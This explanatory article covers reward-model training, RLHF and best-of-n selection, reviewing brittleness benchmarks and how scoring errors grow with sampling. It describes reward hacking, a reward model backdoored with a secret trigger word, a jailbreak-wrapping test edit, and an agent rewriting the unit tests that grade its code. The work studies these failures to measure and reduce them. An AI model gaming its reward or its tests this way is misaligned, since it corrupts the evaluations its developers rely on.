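# How brittle reward models mislead RLHF and best-of-n selection, and what reduces the harm

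## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a human judge would rate the response. Language model developers use these numbers in place of human grades to train a model and to choose among its outputs, because people cannot grade text as fast as a training run produces it.

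The scores can depend on how the input is worded. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reworded test items, includes an example from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then among the best reward models on the standard test, RewardBench. Changing a few words of the input without changing its meaning reversed the model's ranking of two responses.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the full text of a similar reversal. A user writes that they feel much better when drunk. One reply suggests that the user drinks to calm down under stress, and proposes deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The other expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it. The reward model scored the first reply higher. The researchers then reworded both replies, and the second scored higher. In the first reply, "something you use to calm down"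 had become "your go-to for unwinding". The advice was the same, though a strict reader might find the new wording a little breezy.

The researchers deliberately searched for that paraphrase. They measured how strongly the score reacted to each word, had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the most influential places, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. The example shows that such a paraphrase exists, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip the ranking.

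### Training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually build a reward model. They take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Then they train the whole network on human comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer.

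Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Let a be the response that the annotator picked and b the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(annotator picks a) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises the average, over all M comparisons in the data, of

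loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A score of 7 has no meaning on its own, and the comparisons do not determine how a 7 on one prompt relates to a 7 on another.

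The alternative is pointwise regression, which needs ratings instead of comparisons. An annotator gives a response the rating s, and training minimises the average of

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Here the ratings fix the scale. Some developers use both losses. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of released reward models, lists several models that combine Bradley-Terry training with regression on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses that people rated on a set of attributes.

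Neither loss has a term for consistency, so a network is not penalized for giving a training response and its paraphrase very different scores. The network can also lower its loss by relying on any surface feature that happens to correlate with the annotators' choices, such as greater length. Human judgements are expensive, so the datasets are small, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes such overfitting likely.

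### Two uses of the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's score to change a language model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then keep one copy frozen, called the reference policy, and train another, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. A learning algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

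Left to itself, this process can carry the policy far from where it began, towards text that exploits weaknesses of the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the policy is the same as the reference policy. At 3 nats, a typical response from the policy is about twenty times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

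The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), a result restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Scoring a response one point too high therefore multiplies its weight by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits the effect of deserved and undeserved points equally.

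According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, production teams keep updating their preference data and reward models, so "the reward model" is in practice a series of models.

Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without any further training. The reference policy independently generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Every request therefore requires n times as much generation.

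Even so, the procedure amounts to a new policy, because high-scoring responses now come out more often. To see how much more often, give each possible response a position between 0 and 1 according to its rank by score, so that a random sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n samples falls below position t with probability tⁿ. At n = 64 its average position is 64/65, or 98.5 per cent of the way up. From the same reasoning comes a widely used formula for how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy:

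KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one reference sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The win rates, n/(n + 1), are based on the reward model's own scores, and a human judge might disagree with many of the wins. The values in the KL column grow slowly with n. Going from 64 samples to 256 takes four times the sampling compute and adds less than 1.4 nats.

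Earlier papers gave the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, which can be loose. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, best-of-n almost always returns the good one when n is large, so further sampling changes almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

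The bound is tight when repeats among the samples are unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, the bound overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Replies of several paragraphs usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers do not. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate based on the reference probability of the response actually returned. They conjecture, without proof, that its average never falls below the true divergence, and the results of tens of thousands of numerical trials are consistent with this.

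KL divergence measures how far RLHF and best-of-n selection each move from the reference policy, so researchers can compare the quality the two methods reach at the same divergence.

### Three faults

The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, which nobody can measure at scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that moves a policy towards outputs with a higher proxy reward and a lower true quality. Three faults in a reward model can lead to reward hacking, and writers often treat them as one.

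Brittleness is instability under edits that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines it for a pair of responses, a and b, where the reward model scores a higher and people agree that a is better. Suppose someone edits both responses without changing their substance, and people still prefer a. The reward model is unstable on that pair if it now scores the edited b higher than the edited a.

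A reward model with a systematic bias, such as a length bias, consistently adds points for the favored feature, however the response is worded. Even if a length bias is severe, the model can pass every paraphrase test, since a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original. Wang and colleagues name verbosity, formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that annotators tended to approve and that a policy can easily produce.

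A reward model can also give inaccurate scores to responses unlike its training data. Annotators compared a limited range of texts, and the model has to extrapolate outside that range. The resulting scores may be wrong even when they are stable and don't favour any one style.

Each of these can produce the others. A bias looks like brittleness when an edit changes the feature the reward model favours. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a typeset box, while the wrong one always gives it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the numbers, and reward models then picked the correct solution less often. This apparent inconsistency in judging the mathematics may come from a consistent preference for boxed answers.

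Optimisation can turn a reward model's brittleness into bias. Suppose a phrase raises the score by accident. Best-of-n will select samples that contain it, and RLHF will make it more common until the policy uses it in nearly every response. If developers then collect new comparisons from this policy, both responses in nearly every pair will contain the phrase, so annotators' choices between them will provide no evidence against it.

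Either fault can also lead the policy to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation later leads to kinds of text that the data barely covered. The score for such text depends on whatever features went with approval in training. The resulting error is a bias if those features are length and tone, and brittleness if they are incidental word choices. Even a few typing errors can make an ordinary response unlike the training data.

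Some tests are hard to classify. In one test from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the researchers added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the worse answer that it was helpful and safe. This reversed the ranking. They count the edit as meaning-preserving, which seems generous, since a reader who believed the warning would have a reason to rate the answer lower. A consistent preference for reassuring labels would also be a bias.

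If optimising against a reward model lowers true quality in an experiment, the result shows that the model had errors, but not that instability under paraphrase was one of the causes. An agent rewriting the unit tests meant to grade its code is an example of a different fault, because the scorer is a program, not a learned model of preferences.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

Much of the training that once depended on reward models no longer does. For mathematics and code, developers can check an answer against a known solution or run the program, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) says the motive for this change is to prevent reward hacking. Where no such check exists, many developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to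 Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which verifiable and rubric rewards together did better than either alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics still depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the marking.

Learned reward models are now left mostly to judge open-ended quality, which no program can check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's recipe for training an open model with 106 billion parameters, is a recent example. The recipe has eight stages in sequence, with mathematics and coding early and RLHF last. The team chose this order largely by how easily a policy could game each reward, and putting RLHF last shortens the time the policy spends training against the most exposed one. They write that the risk of hacking at this stage "is real", but they kept the stage because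 it works. On Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, it raised the win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on the main set of prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The creative writing score is still below the 60.3 per cent achieved by the developer's own release of the same base model.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a language model to verify answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response and is trained on preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry-style loss. A rubric judge grades long reports. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses both RLHF and verifiable rewards, and studies how the two interact. Reward models are also currently used for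 selection, and *Poolwise* evaluates them for that use.

This division of labour leaves reward models with the tasks on which they may be least dependable. In *Reward Auditor*, which presents a method for detecting systematic weaknesses under realistic edits, Zang, Wei and colleagues report that reward models hold up in objective domains but are brittle in subjective ones. The boxed-answer problems show that there are exceptions in objective domains. The brittleness of reward models in subjective domains is more troubling for anyone who runs RLHF today, because automatic checks cannot replace them there.

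## How to test a reward model for brittleness

A brittleness test uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have already judged which response is better. The tester scores both responses with the reward model, edits the pair in a way that should not change which is better, such as paraphrasing both, and scores them again. The usual measure of brittleness is how much the edits lower ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher.

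A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed rankings. Suppose a reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly. After an edit, it gets 80 of those wrong and 50 of the other 100 right. Accuracy falls only from 90 to 87 per cent, but 130 rankings have changed.

Both responses need the same edit. Wu and colleagues give the example of putting quotation marks around a response, which keeps its meaning but could reasonably lead a reader to rate it a little lower. If both responses get the quotation marks, both ratings drop equally, and their ranking should stay the same.

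Two of their edits to Python programs show how much this matters. Adding the comment "bad" to every line of both programs lowered the accuracy of nine of the ten reward models by at most 7 points. Adding "bad" to the better program and "good" to the worse one lowered it by 35 to 86 points. The comments don't affect what either program does, but in the second edit they are false evidence about which program is better, so that edit tests for a bias towards labels rather than for instability.

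Checking whether an edit changes the ranking of two responses is safer than checking whether it changes their raw scores, because few edits preserve quality exactly. If an edit makes both responses slightly worse, both scores may drop for good reason, but the ranking still shouldn't change.

### reWordBench

reWordBench (Wu et al., EMNLP 2025) applies 28 edits to the pairs in RewardBench. Nine are fixed templates that insert or re-encode text. Ten imitate noise that might occur in use, such as typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers chose all 28 without searching for any particular model's weak points.

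The ten reward models came from the top of the RewardBench ranking on 2 December 2024. Seven were classifiers with 3 to 27 billion parameters, which score one response at a time. The other three, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, were generative reward models, which are language models that read both responses and name the better one. The table gives the range of results for eight of the edits, and a negative drop means a gain.

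| Group | Edit | Smallest and largest drop in accuracy among the ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of each response | −4 to 2 |
| Template | Copy the better response in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 to 43 |
| Template | Shift every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet | 5 to 64 |
| Noise | Delete one random word from the prompt and from each response | −1 to 4 |
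| Noise | Mistype 30 per cent of words by hitting a neighbouring key | −6 to 17 |
| Targeted | Compress Python programs by renaming variables and removing spaces | −3 to 18 |
| Targeted | Exchange the answer formats in mathematics problems | −1 to 23 |
| Targeted | Wrap a harmful request in a widely shared jailbreak prompt | −8 to 82 |

Both types of model had large drops in accuracy, at every size. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, which a human reader would not notice, reduced most models to between 51 and 63 per cent, not far above the score of about 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some results were far below chance. Shifting every letter of the prompt by two places left GRM-Llama3-8B ranking only 19 per cent of pairs correctly.

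The likely cause of the mathematics result is that only the correct solutions box the final answer, so a reward model can rank these pairs well without assessing the mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats so that only the wrong solutions boxed the answer, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95 to 73 per cent. Across the models, scores generally fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, as one would expect if the models gave higher scores for the box itself.

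If that bonus is k and the content alone would produce a score gap of g, the gap is g + k in the original pair and g − k after the exchange. The exchange therefore shifts the gap by 2k, and a correctly ranked pair flips whenever g is less than k. Putting both answers in the same format would be a milder test that measures g directly.

The fall from 95 to 73 was the largest among the ten models. Half of them lost 8 points or less on this edit, and internlm2-20b-reward gained 1 point.

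The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. The top model on a leaderboard may therefore be the one that best fits the leaderboard's wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) found the same effect in ordinary language models, where a single edit to the prompts changed the relative order of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases.

One of the ten models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, ranked only 71 per cent of the original pairs correctly, which is low for a model from the top of the leaderboard, and several edits unexpectedly raised its accuracy. Adding the comment "bad" to every line of both programs raised it from 70 to 91 per cent. Wu and colleagues average their results differently from the leaderboard, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a tester who saw such a low starting accuracy would do well to check the scoring set-up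 before drawing conclusions about the edits.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

Ranking accuracy doesn't detect when an edit shrinks the gap between two responses' rewards without reversing their order. Suppose the better response leads by 3 points before an edit and by 1 point afterwards. The ranking is still right, but the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better response falls from 0.95 to 0.73.

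Reward Auditor, which Zang and colleagues released in December 2025 as a work in progress, measures it. For each pair, the method takes the probability before the edit and subtracts the probability after it. Call the result d. The effect size is

average of d / standard deviation of d

An effect size of 0.5 means that the average loss of confidence is half as large as the typical spread of these losses.

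The next step checks whether the loss could be due to chance. If the edit had no effect, "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, and each d could as easily have had the opposite sign. The program flips the signs at random over many rounds and counts how often the resulting loss is at least as strong as the real one. If this happens in c of B rounds, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits each, for a total of 260 tests. Even if no edit had any effect, the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 13 false alarms. They therefore adjusted the thresholds with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

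Five of the edits alter the prompt, such as by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses by swapping in synonyms, lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, translating them, or combining the last three. On chat prompts, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. Extra quotation marks affected only two models, and extra spaces around punctuation affected three. Zang and colleagues conclude that many reward models have overfitted to the wording and structure of winning responses. They report that 80.7 per cent of models had at least one failure, but their table marks 22 of 26, or 84.6 per cent.

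Finding no significant failure is weak evidence that a reward model is stable. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is among the four models without one, but its ranking reversed after a few changed words in the example that opened the previous section, and it lost 15 points under paraphrasing in reWordBench. The two tests used different edits and different pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement, but sample size may explain more. Zang and colleagues took their pairs from the chat part of RM-Bench, which has only 129 samples according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). The model's effect sizes reached 0.19, and a loss of that size can easily miss significance in such a small set once the thresholds allow for ten tests.

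Comparisons between models also need care, because the probability depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model typically scores good responses 20 points above bad ones, the probability is close to 1 before the edit and stays there even if the edit halves the gap.

### Searching for reversals

The tests described so far apply the same edits to every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead looks for an edit to each pair that reverses the model's preference. Besides the paraphrase search described earlier, the researchers append the misleading warnings and assurances. They try several stock phrases for these and count a success if any of them reverses the preference.

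The search used pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, paraphrases reversed between 31 and 53 per cent of these rankings, depending on the model, and labels reversed between 27 and 76 per cent. Earlier researchers had sabotaged one of the four reward models by training it to respond to a secret trigger word. That word reversed over 92 per cent of the model's correct rankings, but this figure does not measure ordinary brittleness.

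These percentages are much higher than the drops in reWordBench, but they come from a search for harmful edits rather than from fixed edits. They also include only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Any noisy change to the scores would cause some of these, along with some changes from wrong to right.

The model's starting accuracy also affects how to interpret its reversal rate. The Skywork model based on Llama ranked 62 per cent of the harmlessness pairs correctly. On pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it ranked only 28 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. Its correct rankings on TruthfulQA may well have been close calls, which are easy to reverse, so the 63 per cent reversal rate for paraphrases on that set probably overstates how fragile the model's confident rankings are.

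The researchers then looked for the cause inside the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell reversed pairs from the originals. For paraphrases of the harmlessness pairs, it was right 94.6 per cent of the time on the Llama-based model, compared with 50.9 per cent for a classifier that used the raw activity.

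This method may partly be detecting GPT-4o's prose rather than brittleness, because the comparison was between rewritten pairs and untouched ones, not between rewrites that reversed the verdict and rewrites that didn't. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent.

The evidence that particular features cause the reversals is also mixed. For labels and trigger words, the features that reacted most strongly traced back to the inserted words. For paraphrases, the influence was spread across the text. In one check on the sabotaged model, suppressing 200 features that paraphrasing had activated restored 35.4 per cent of the reversed verdicts, while suppressing 200 randomly chosen features restored 34.8 per cent.

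On the Llama-based model, a learned correction to the score, added without retraining, restored 81 per cent of the verdicts that labels had reversed but only about 21 per cent of those that paraphrases had reversed. Paraphrases were harder to correct for, perhaps because they involve features that also carry legitimate meaning.

### Edits that change more than wording

All of these results assume that the better response is still better after the edit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-made edits don't strictly guarantee this, though they found them reasonable in a small manual check. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the better answer, "Dolphin and shark," becomes "Dolphin in Shark" after a round trip through speech synthesis and speech recognition. The worse answer, a longer sentence, now mentions "sharps" but still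 names whales and dolphins. It would be reasonable for a reward model to change its preference here, because the same damage harms a short answer more than a long one.

Rewriting by a language model can also improve a response. When Reward Auditor expands a weak answer into a longer, structured one, the rewriter may repair it. Zang and colleagues say in one place that their response edits keep the meaning and in another that they alter its "semantic core", so it is somewhat unclear how to interpret their results for synonyms and translation. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports no human check of its paraphrases.

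Other edits preserve the correct ranking of the responses but produce text unlike anything a reward model has to judge in practice. Few users, for example, encode their prompts in a cipher. The template that Wu and colleagues print for the two-place shift also wrongly gives the shift as thirteen places. If the models received that text, their failures on it are very weak evidence of brittleness.

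A brittleness test may use edited text that the policy would never produce. For example, a policy trained on ordinary prose is unlikely to mix in Cyrillic letters, so a reward model's errors on such text may never matter in training, though they could matter when outsiders write the text being scored. Differences in synonyms, length and Markdown are more likely to matter in training, because samples from the same policy vary in these ways.

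Paraphrasing does not always change a reward model's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs a response that follows a particular user's criteria with one that violates them. It reports that the reward models' preferences held up after the responses were paraphrased to rule out stylistic shortcuts. The pairs, the models or the paraphrases may explain the difference from reWordBench. Neither result establishes how a particular reward model will behave on a particular developer's prompts.

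### Errors that cancel out

Editing both responses alike can hide brittleness that matters in best-of-n selection. Suppose a good response scores 5 and a weaker one scores 4, and their paraphrases score 2 and 1. The order is the same, so the test records no failure. But best-of-n candidates don't all share one style. If the good answer appears in the paraphrased style and the weaker one in the original style, the weaker one outscores the good one 4 to 2.

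Wu and colleagues found that some edits drastically changed the scores but barely changed ranking accuracy, so they regard the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the effect of brittleness. Score changes can affect reinforcement learning even when the ranking stays the same, because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

A tester can check whether an edit reverses the reward model's preference by comparing the edited worse response with the unedited better one, and the edited better response with the unedited worse one. The test is fair only if the edit barely changes the response's quality, as when a synonym replaces a word. A page of typing errors would change it too much. For process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, *EST-PRM* (2026) similarly measures undeserved rises in score separately from any weakening of the link between score and correctness.

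A reward model needs to be accurate as well as stable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a paraphrase test for reward models that take images as well as text, found that some models were accurate on average but changed their judgement when the instruction was reworded. It notes that a model can also be stable but systematically wrong. *HARVE* (2026) tests for systematic errors with pairs in which one response is sound and the other games the reward model. Eight open reward models chose the sound response in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs on average. When the manipulation consisted of removing hedges, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the sound response only 21 per cent of the time.

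### What to record

The test record should start with the exact version of the reward model, where the response pairs came from, and who decided which response was better. Pairs from the developer's own policy are better than a public benchmark because they contain the variation the reward model will have to score.

For each edit, the record should state whether it changed the prompt, the responses or both, and which program did the rewriting. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B for their paraphrases, while *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used GPT-4o to rebuild the reWordBench edits, so two reWordBench scores can come from different text. Making more than one paraphrase of each item also helps, because a single one may be unrepresentative by chance. *RMGAP* (2026) makes two for every prompt. If the tester searched for harmful edits, the record should report the number of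 attempts per pair with the success rate.

The results should include accuracy before and after each edit, and separate counts of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. An average over all edits is much less useful, because one extreme edit can dominate it. The counts can also be used to calculate a margin of error. In the example of 1,000 pairs, where 80 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the 3-point drop in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 129 pairs and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

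The tester should also keep the raw scores, so that shifts common to both responses remain visible. People should read a random sample of the edited pairs, without seeing the scores, and say which response is better. If readers reverse their own verdict on 5 per cent of the pairs, a reward model that reverses its preference on 6 per cent shows little sign of brittleness. Developers who later train the reward model on paraphrases to steady its scores will need to test it on some edits that were not used in training, or they will measure only how well it learned the training edits.

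## How best-of-n selection amplifies scoring errors

A response can win best-of-n selection because it is good or because the reward model overrated it. As n grows, the winning score rises, and the reward model tends to overrate the winner by more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

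Ranking accuracy is an average over many pairs, most of which have ordinary scores. Best-of-n with a large n returns responses from the very top of the ranking, so errors there matter far more than errors elsewhere.

### Quality along the ranking

If we rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, with positions from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) as in the earlier KL calculation, Q(u) is the average true quality of the responses at position u. Q would never fall as u increases if the reward model were perfect, and it would be flat if the model scored at random.

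The highest of n independent samples lands below u with probability uⁿ, so the probability density of the winner's position is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying the quality at each position by this density and adding up the results gives the expected quality of the response that best-of-n returns:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The derivation assumes independent samples and no tied scores. It holds whatever causes the reward model's errors, including brittleness, bias and poor extrapolation. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves V(n) unchanged. For a set of prompts, the same formula holds with Q averaged over the prompts.

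At n = 1, the density of the winner's position is the same throughout the ranking, so V(1) is the average quality of a random response. At n = 64, the density is 64 at the top of the ranking and almost zero at the median. The winner comes from the top fraction δ of the ranking with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

### A flaw in the top 1 per cent

Suppose that Q is 0.4 below the median, 0.8 from there to the 99th percentile, and only 0.1 in the top 1 per cent. Quality here could be the chance that a response is correct. V(n) is then the quality of each of the three parts, multiplied by the chance that the winner comes from it:

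V(n) = 0.4(0.5ⁿ) + 0.8(0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.1(1 − 0.99ⁿ)
= 0.1 + 0.7(0.99ⁿ) − 0.4(0.5ⁿ)

In the last column of the table, where the reward model doesn't have the flaw, Q stays at 0.8 throughout.

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Expected quality | Expected quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.696 | 0.800 |
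| 64 | 47.4% | 0.468 | 0.800 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.153 | 0.800 |

Expected quality peaks at n = 5. By n = 64, it is lower than that of a single random sample, even though it requires 64 times as much generation.

The reason for the early peak is easiest to see by adding one sample at a time. A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. It moves the selection past position u if the current winner is below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new sample lands above u, which has probability 1 − u. In this example, quality rises by 0.4 at the median and falls by 0.7 at the 99th percentile, so

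V(n + 1) − V(n) = 0.4(0.5ⁿ)(0.5) − 0.7(0.99ⁿ)(0.01)

The first term, the gain from leaving the bottom half, halves with each added sample. The second, the loss from entering the flawed slice, starts much smaller but shrinks by only 1 per cent per sample. The fifth sample gains 0.0125 and loses 0.0067. The sixth gains 0.0063 and loses 0.0067, so it causes a small net loss.

The flaw barely changes measures that average over all responses. It lowers the average quality of a random response by 0.007. If quality is the chance that a response is correct, the flaw lowers ranking accuracy from 70.8 to 69.3 per cent on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. A developer comparing two reward models could dismiss that difference, yet at n = 64 the flaw lowers expected quality by 0.33.

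Testing with a small n doesn't reliably reveal such a flaw either. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. For a flaw in the top 0.1 per cent, that multiplier is 0.016 at n = 16 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. Quality may therefore rise up to the largest n tested and still fall at larger n.

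### When quality has a single peak

The example has one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues claim that best-of-n can never have more. Under their theorem, which covers any true quality that stays within fixed limits, V(n) changes direction at most once. Quality can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

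As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose Q is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again in the top 1 per cent, and 0 everywhere else. Then

V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This value changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falling to 0.29 at n = 25, and then climbing towards 1. The proof by Khalaf and colleagues relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but they apply it to a function that changes with n.

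Gui and colleagues prove a narrower version. V(n) can't change direction more times than Q does. If Q never falls, neither does V(n). If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has a single peak, which may be at n = 1. For large enough n, V(n) moves in the same direction as Q does at the very top of the ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right whenever Q changes direction at most once. That may be a reasonable assumption for a single prompt, but it is less safe for an average over prompts. Q may peak low in the ranking on easy prompts and high in the ranking on hard ones, and the average of the two can change direction several times. With a single peak, a developer choosing n can stop at the first value where another sample no longer helps, but with several changes of direction that could be the wrong place to stop.

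### How the distribution of errors decides the result

Whether Q bends down at the top depends on what an extremely high score indicates about a response. Gui and colleagues start with a simple model in which the score is true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and quality has upper and lower limits. A response that scores far above the upper limit may be a good response with a large error or a bad response with a slightly larger one. The score is evidence of quality only to the extent that the slightly larger error is rarer.

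Suppose half the responses have quality 1, half have quality 0, and the error has probability density p. The odds that a response with score s has quality 1 are then p(s − 1) to p(s). The table gives these odds for four kinds of error. In the last row, the error depends on quality, so p(s − 1) uses the error density for responses of quality 1, and p(s) uses the density for responses of quality 0.

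| Errors | Odds at score 2 | Odds at score 5 | Odds at score 10 | Quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 90 | 13,000 | Keeps improving towards 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off at 0.73 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Rises, then returns to 0.5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good responses and 1.5 for bad | 2.2 | 0.13 | Almost 0 | Rises, then falls towards 0 |

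When errors are Gaussian, large ones become rare so quickly that a higher score is always better evidence of quality, so V(n) never falls as n increases. This result requires errors to be independent of quality and have the same distribution for every response, but it doesn't require quality to be bounded.

Noise of this kind still makes best-of-n less effective. If quality is also Gaussian and half the variance of the scores is error, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. So if wording affects scores like independent Gaussian noise, a brittle reward model reduces the benefit of sampling but does not make a larger n harmful.

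The density of Laplace errors shrinks by a constant factor with each additional unit of error. Beyond a certain point, a higher score provides no further evidence of quality, and quality levels off between the average and the best possible without declining. The plateau depends on the limits on quality and on independence.

Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t or Pareto distribution, are different because an extreme error is not much rarer than a slightly smaller one. As n grows, the highest scores become almost uninformative about quality, and V(n) returns to the average quality of a random response. If some n does better than random, there must then be a best n, and drawing more samples cannot improve on it. This result depends heavily on the limits on quality. If a few responses could be extraordinarily good, high scores could also come from high quality, and the outcome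 would depend on the distributions of both quality and error.

Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed share of otherwise Gaussian errors is heavy-tailed, quality eventually returns to the average as n grows. A smaller share only delays the return. A reward model that is usually steady but on rare occasions gives an enormous score to an accidental phrase might fit this description. The brittleness tests in the previous section mostly measure how often rankings flip or how much confidence drops on average. They don't establish how large the rarest score changes are, which determines which of the first three rows of the table applies.

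In the last row, the errors are stillGhaussian but are no longer independent of response quality, because their spread depends on it. If one quality level has a wider spread than all the others, almost all of the highest scores come from that level. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random. This can happen even when the reward model is right about which group is better on average.

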